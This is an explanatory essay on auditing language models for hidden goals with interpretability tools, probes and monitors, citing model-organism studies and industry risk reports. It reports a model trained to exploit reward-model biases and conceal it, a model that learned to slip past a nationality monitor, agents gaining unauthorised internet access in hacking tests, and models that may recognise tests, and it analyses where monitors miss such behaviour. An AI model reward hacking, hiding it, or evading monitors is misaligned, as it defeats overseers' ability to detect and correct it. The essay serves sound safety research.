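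The team also ran a full audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from reward models, which score answers during training. They had first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate. They then taught it to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditing agent had to find out that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

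Agents with an NLA could do this even without access to the training data. SAEs trained on ordinary text didn't reliably help. The SAEs had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Readable neurons could easily have the same problem, because an accurate label for a chocolate neuron wouldn't reveal why the model keeps adding chocolate.

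The NLA's output depended on where the team applied it. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model described particular biases but never mentioned reward models. NLAs also get many details wrong. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a specific source that wasn't in the passage. Broad themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred across several tokens. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but can't check claims about the model's beliefs that way.

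NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, in addition to the initial training on summaries. Each description is about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about 5 million tokens of text. The team considers this impractical for much longer conversations. Reading neuron activations takes almost no extra compute, because the model computes them anyway.

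| Tool | What the auditor needs | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | the model's weights and neuron labels, plus a base model for comparisons | specific parts to switch off or strengthen | usually a weaker detector than a trained classifier |
| Probe | activations and examples of the behaviour | a cheap score in real time | only looks for what somebody thought of |
| NLA | activations and two extra language models to train | descriptions in plain English | false details and high cost |
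| ADL | both models and some ordinary text | words and sample text related to the fine-tuning | relies on traces that may be unusually strong in model organisms |

These tools would work well together. An auditor could use an NLA on a few suspicious conversations to get ideas about possible hidden behaviour, test those ideas on neurons, and then train a probe to detect the behaviour in future conversations.

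### False alarms

A company that monitors millions of conversations, nearly all of them harmless, faces the same problem as the judge that flagged passages for the Colorado neuron. Suppose a detector catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. These figures are invented, but the detector would be a good one by most standards. In 10,000 conversations it catches 0.95 harmful ones on average, and it flags about 100 harmless ones:

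$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.01\times 9{,}999}\approx\frac{1}{106}$$

About one alarm in 106 is real. With a million conversations a day, the detector would raise about 10,100 alarms. If a person needed two minutes to check each one, the company would need 42 people working eight hours a day to find 95 harmful conversations.

Catching the last 5% would hardly change this, but reducing false alarms would help a lot. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations instead of 1%, about one alarm in 12 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, it could flag only about one harmless conversation in 10,500. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was that low, an auditor would need to run the detector on more than 30,000 harmless conversations without a single false alarm.

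A second check on every flagged conversation also helps. If another detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, nearly half of the conversations that both flagged would be harmful. But two detectors that use the same activations will probably make many of the same mistakes. A neuron and a probe might both flag a crime novelist's questions about poison, so a person or a very different tool would be better for the second check.

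The same detector would be excellent for finding reward hacking at the rates Goodfire found. If half of all runs involve hacking, 99% of its alarms are correct. Goodfire's probes could therefore be very useful in training even if they raised far too many false alarms in everyday use. Neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but they may still be good enough for an audit, where a false lead means running one extra experiment, though not for monitoring everyone's conversations.

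### What model organisms can and cannot prove

Researchers use model organisms because they already know what an auditor should find. If an auditor reports that a model gives dangerous financial advice, the people who trained it can check whether they planted that behaviour. The results of Shone and Dunlap and of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore show that their tools can find at least some real flaws, which plausible neuron labels alone could not establish.

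But the planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. The best evidence comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, in which ADL could identify the subject of the fine-tuning from the first few tokens of unrelated text. The paper suggests that this may be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its training performance by becoming biased towards baking in every context.

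This would also make a neuron audit easier. If fine-tuning adds a constant vector $\delta$ to the residual stream, then, ignoring normalisation, the gate value of a neuron in the next layer becomes

$$w_{gate}\cdot(x+\delta)=w_{gate}\cdot x+w_{gate}\cdot\delta$$

The extra amount $w_{gate}\cdot\delta$ is the same on every text. If $\delta$ points towards baking, the gates of baking neurons open a little further even in conversations about tax, so an auditor could find those neurons by comparing the two models on almost any text. ADL found such traces in emergent misalignment and subliminal learning organisms, which are two of the three kinds that Shone and Dunlap used.

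Mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning mostly removed the traces, though the model sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise concludes that a model organism's interpretability depends strongly on how researchers trained it. A company's ordinary training covers thousands of subjects, so an unwanted behaviour learned during it might leave no such traces.

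The base model is another advantage that real auditors may lack. Comparing two versions of a model reveals a flaw only if one version has it and the other doesn't. If a model learned to deceive people from its original training text, the base model could have the same neurons doing the same thing, and the comparison would show almost no difference. A company's final model also differs from its base model in many intended ways, so a harmful change would be one among thousands. Saved copies from different points in training would narrow the search. The outside assessors now working within OpenAI can get these copies when they need them for an evaluation, but most auditors can't.

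The Haiku model with the invented Oxford study is more realistic in both respects, because its training had several stages and the agents investigated it without comparing it with a clean version. But they still knew that something was wrong with it. In real audits, many models may have no planted motive. An agent that always finds a convincing story would score perfectly on model organisms, but it would also report a hidden motive in every model that had none.

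A harder test of neuron audits would mix flawed models with harmless ones, use broad training data for both, and withhold the base model. Auditors would have to identify which models were flawed as well as what was wrong with them, so the test would also measure how often they wrongly flagged harmless models.

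## Whether readable neurons can reveal a model's goals

Readable neurons should help a good deal with finding harmful goals and much less with ruling them out. An auditor can usually back up a report of a hidden flaw with examples of it, but an auditor who reports that a model is harmless can only describe a search that found nothing.

### Finding a goal and ruling one out

For an auditor's purposes, a model has a goal if it steers towards some outcome in many different circumstances and changes its methods when one stops working. Suppose a model that handles a company's purchasing keeps giving orders to one supplier. This could be just a bad habit, such as choosing whichever supplier comes first in the list or favouring a name that appeared often in its training text. Or the model could have the goal of enriching that supplier.

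These explanations make different predictions. If the model just picks the first name, reordering the list will change which supplier gets the orders. If it has a goal of favouring one supplier, it should find another way to do so when the auditor blocks the obvious one. For example, if asked only to draft the rules for a tender, it might write rules that only that supplier could meet. If an auditor sees this, and can remove every form of the favouritism by changing some part of the network, they have strong evidence that the model has the goal.

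Weaker evidence can easily mislead. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) borrow a distinction from animal research between instinctive deception, such as an opossum playing dead, and deception meant to change what another believes, such as a poker player's bluff. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden could be doing either. One test is whether it gives up when its owner is obviously sceptical.

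They apply the same reasoning to a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It could have learned this as a reflex, without planning to conceal anything.

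Smith and colleagues explain the general difficulty in terms of beliefs, desires and actions. Anyone who knows two of these can make a reasonable guess at the third. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and work out its beliefs from what it does. But researchers are unsure about both the beliefs and the desires of a language model.

Readable neurons could provide some of the missing information about the model's beliefs. If they show that the purchasing model represents a rival's offer as cheaper, but its report to its employer still lists the favoured supplier as cheapest, a mistake about prices is a much less likely explanation. So neurons might help an auditor identify a goal even if no neuron represents that goal.

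To rule a goal out, an auditor has to know how often the search would have missed one. Let $p$ be the probability of a harmful goal before the audit, and $m$ the chance that the audit misses a goal that is there. If the audit never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the probability falls to

$$\frac{p\,m}{p\,m+(1-p)}$$

If the probability starts at 5%, an audit that finds nothing lowers it to about 1% if the audit misses 20% of goals, but only to about 4% if it misses 80%. The second audit would hardly be worth doing as a safety check, although it might have found something.

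Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard it is to estimate $m$, though the search was for incidents, not goals. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet during a hacking test, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It missed a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the search had left out, where Claude also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

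Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that missed half of all incidents would still have a one in 16 chance of catching four out of four. By the usual 95% standard, the miss rate could be as high as 53%:

$$1-0.05^{1/4}\approx 0.53$$

Researchers are in a worse position with harmful goals because they don't have even four confirmed cases from ordinary training. Tests on model organisms measure how often a method misses planted flaws, but those may be unusually easy to find. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. Researchers could therefore build a detector that worked perfectly and be unable to prove it.

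### Why a goal may have no neuron of its own

A model needs a concept of bribery to refuse a bribe, so a neuron for bribery, however clearly labeled, doesn't reveal whether the model will take a bribe or refuse it. An auditor would prefer a neuron that has to fire whenever the model pursues a harmful goal. Smith and colleagues call this the easy case for detecting deception, and they include in it signals that accompany deception without causing it. They consider it an open empirical question whether models have such consistent signals.

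The purchasing model could favour its supplier without a neuron for that goal. Its neurons for price, delivery time and reliability might all do what their labels describe, while later connections give extra weight to whichever of these the supplier does well on. As with the three neurons that together identify a lie, none of the labels would mention the goal.

Attention could do it too. Suppose an attention head retrieves the supplier's good reviews but not the bad ones. The neurons would then accurately represent the evidence that reached them, and someone who read only the neurons would see a fair judgement of that evidence, even though it had been selected to favor the supplier.

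The goal could also come from the context. If a note left over from an earlier session tells the model to favour the supplier, the weights need not contain anything about that supplier. The neurons involved would be the ones the model uses to follow instructions in every other task. This case is easier in one way, because anyone can read the note. But Smith and colleagues point out that a language model's beliefs depend on context far more than a person's or an animal's do, so a model could pursue a goal in one conversation and show no trace of it in the next.

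Some goals might be visible only across a long task. Suppose a model chooses between two equally good suppliers and picks one of them 53% of the time. Over 1,000 purchases, an unbiased model would give each supplier about 500 orders, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 530 could still be luck. Over 10,000 purchases, the standard deviation is 50, so 5,300 would almost certainly not be luck. No single decision would look odd, and neither would the neurons behind it. The company's accountants would probably notice the bias in the order totals before an interpretability researcher found it in the neurons.

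Smith and colleagues imagine a chess program that often uses discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. It does this so regularly that its opponents can plan around the habit. The program need not have any part that represents discovered attacks, because each one can emerge separately from its search through possible moves. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work quite this way. The example shows only that a regular pattern of behaviour can exist without a common cause inside the program.

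Seeking access to more computer systems could be a pattern of this sort. Extra access helps with many tasks, so an agent that planned each task well might seek it in nearly all of them, even if it had no neuron for wanting access. Safety researchers worry about this behaviour, and a search of neuron labels might well miss it.

### The poles that nobody can explain yet

Even if every harmful goal left traces in individual neurons, an auditor would still have to deal with the neurons that nobody understands. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3-32B as a dense model, so every token passes through all of its neurons. Together, those neurons have about 3.3 million poles. If researchers don't yet understand 2 to 4% of the poles, as Cammarata estimates, about 66,000 to 131,000 are unexplained, or roughly 1,000 to 2,000 per layer. His percentages are rough, so the true number could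 easily fall outside this range.

These poles matter little to an auditor who is looking for leads. Suppose a harmful goal depends on 200 poles, roughly the number of neurons in Transluce's circuit for subject-verb agreement. If 4% of poles are unexplained and they are scattered at random, about eight of the 200 would be unexplained and the other 192 would have labels. Even if the goal depended on just five poles, the chance that all five were unexplained would be

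$$0.04^5\approx 10^{-7}$$

or about one in ten million.

But an auditor who wants to rule out a goal can't assume that the unexplained poles are scattered at random. They may be unexplained because they respond to things that people have no words for, or to situations that were rare in the texts the agents used. An unfamiliar goal might well involve either. And 66,000 poles are enough for more than 300 separate mechanisms of 200 poles each.

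More work by agents will probably shrink this residue, and the cost is modest. At ten cents a pole, the price assumed earlier for Llama 3.3 70B, an agent could examine every pole in Qwen3-32B for about $330,000. Sampling would be cheaper but much less informative. If an agent examined 1,000 random poles and found none harmful, we could be 95% confident only that no more than about 9,800 harmful ones remained. The agent would have to examine about 49,000 random poles, and again find none harmful, to bring that limit below 200.

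The labeled poles could be a bigger problem than the unexplained ones. If 1% of the labels left out a second function, more than 31,000 poles would be doing something their labels don't cover. The auditor knows which poles are unexplained and can treat them with suspicion, but has nothing to show which labels are incomplete.

Even a complete and correct set of labels would describe only the parts of a model, so Hilton could accept them all and still stand by his estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

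### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that locating a model's concepts is far from enough to predict its thoughts, especially where they differ from human thought. Part of the problem is that someone can know the parts without knowing what they do together. For example, someone could learn every concept a chess grandmaster uses and still be unable to predict her next move.

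The part about departures from human thought is more specific to neurons, because people and agents write all the labels in human terms. A neuron labelled "harm to people" might really track only harm that somebody will notice. People mostly write about harm that somebody noticed, so the label would predict the neuron's activations very well on almost any text and could easily pass Goodfire's tests. A model that relied on this neuron to avoid causing harm would behave well until it came across a harm that nobody would notice, which is when an overseer most needs the label to be right.

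The obvious objection is that predicting a model's next step is the wrong test of whether an overseer knows its goals. A spectator who can't predict any of a grandmaster's moves can still predict that she will try to win, and doctors diagnose plenty of illnesses without being able to simulate the patient. Similarly, an overseer might establish that a model is trying to deceive its users without being able to say what it will compute next.

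This seems right about finding a goal. The auditor of the purchasing model only has to show that it keeps working for one supplier, not predict each purchase. But to rule out harmful goals, an auditor must predict, if only coarsely, how the model would act in situations nobody has tried, including those where its concepts differ most from ours. Yudkowsky's standard is therefore too strict for an audit that looks for flaws, but much closer to the right one for an audit meant to certify a model as safe.

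Optimists can accept that labels don't predict a model's thoughts and still consider the labels essential, because researchers can hardly explain how a model's parts work together before they know what the parts are. The best precedent is Cammarata's retrained version of InceptionV1. He calls it the first non-trivial neural network that he feels he mostly understands, and he reached that understanding by studying its neurons and circuits directly.

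This precedent is encouraging, but an image classifier only labels pictures, which doesn't involve planning long tasks or deceiving anyone. Probes, natural language autoencoders and behavioural tests all work without readable parts, so some kinds of oversight don't need them. Explaining step by step why a model did something comes closer to requiring them.

Optimists also reply that AI agents can do the labour. Agents can clearly label neurons, because a program can check whether a label predicts a neuron's activations and reject it if it doesn't. But there is no comparable data for checking a motive that an agent proposes. Until researchers have some confirmed cases, agents could write thousands of plausible accounts of a model's motives and nobody would know which to believe. The extra labour would help most in experiments like the tender test, where a proposed goal has to predict something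 the agent hasn't yet seen.

The choice of agents for this work also matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from Claude models. Such a review may well find errors. But if a model did have a harmful goal, an auditor should be wary of relying on copies of that model, or on closely related models, to report it.

### What developers and reviewers now accept

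The same report illustrates how much besides interpretability a company needs to argue that its models have no hidden goals. Anthropic judges it very unlikely that the models in the report have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. It bases this on its experience with earlier models and with training processes it designed to be adversarial, the particular training these models received, and an assessment of the finished models. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic reaches the stronger conclusion by combining them.

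Combining tests works if they would fail for different reasons. Under the formula for a search that found nothing, adding a second audit that also misses 20% of goals, independently of the first, lowers the probability that the model has such a goal from about 1% to about 0.2%. If the second audit misses the same goals as the first, the probability stays at about 1%. Two of the limitations Anthropic lists could affect several tests at once: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

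A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could pass every behavioural test while its neurons for exams and evaluations fire strongly. A neuron audit and a behavioural test would then miss different problems, so using both would be better than using either alone. This is a good argument for including neurons in the evidence, even if neuron audits miss a lot.

The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would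 detect a higher risk. In other words, they had no good reason to believe that $m$ was small. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker after seeing some examples left out of the public version.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change any conclusions. The central judgement is uncomfortable for Anthropic in any case, because reassurance based on limited capabilities weakens each time the company trains a more capable model.

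The problem extends well beyond one company. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or taught it to do well on the benchmarks. She worries that it is premature to talk about outside auditors verifying safety claims when companies don't make claims that anyone could cleanly verify.

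Anthropic's interpretability team announced in December that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. Lindsey describes the team's original agenda as fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how the components interact. Complete understanding proved difficult to reach. The team now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to study models at higher levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

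If Cammarata is right, readable neurons would provide many of the components for the old agenda with almost no effort. They would help much less with explaining how those components interact, so Anthropic's change of direction makes sense whether or not he is right.

The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them in production. But Lindsey reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Neuron labels have been used far less in real investigations, so there is currently no good reason to rely on them more heavily than on the translation tools.

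### Where readable neurons would help now

Readable neurons have several uses that don't require ruling anything out, and the most obvious is generating leads. Auditors have already used neurons as leads to hidden behaviour in model organisms. In the purchasing case, an auditor might see the supplier's neuron fire while the model compares anonymous bids. That wouldn't prove the model had a goal, since it might only have recognised the supplier's writing style, but it would be a good reason to run the tender test.

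Neurons may be even better suited to explaining incidents, because investigators already know which transcript to study instead of searching millions of harmless ones. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decision. In all four cases Anthropic assessed, the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. If Claude thought the real systems were part of the exercise, the incidents look very different from a deliberate attack on strangers.

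Investigators could test that explanation by restarting the model just before it broke in and running it 100 times, then repeating this with the neurons for simulations and exercises switched off. If the break-in happened in 80 of the ordinary runs and only 15 of the altered ones, the belief that the target was simulated was probably an important cause. If it happened about 80 times either way, the innocent explanation would be less likely, although the belief could also be stored outside those neurons. As a control, investigators could switch off randomly chosen neurons instead.

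Neurons could also help check other tools. If a natural language autoencoder's output indicates that a model suspects a test, a researcher can check whether neurons for tests were active at that token. Neurons could also help with the improved J++ lens, which filters out some of the spurious words that the original lens produces. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the improved lens more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. When a surprising word remains after filtering, neurons could help a researcher decide whether it is spurious.

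The check is much weaker if the neuron labels come from the tool under examination. Shone and Dunlap choose neurons partly by the words that the J-lens assigns to them, so their selection can't independently support a J-lens reading. Descriptions based on experiments with a neuron's inputs, like Goodfire's, would be better. When a description and a lens disagree, a researcher can switch the neuron off and see which one predicted the change in the model's answer.
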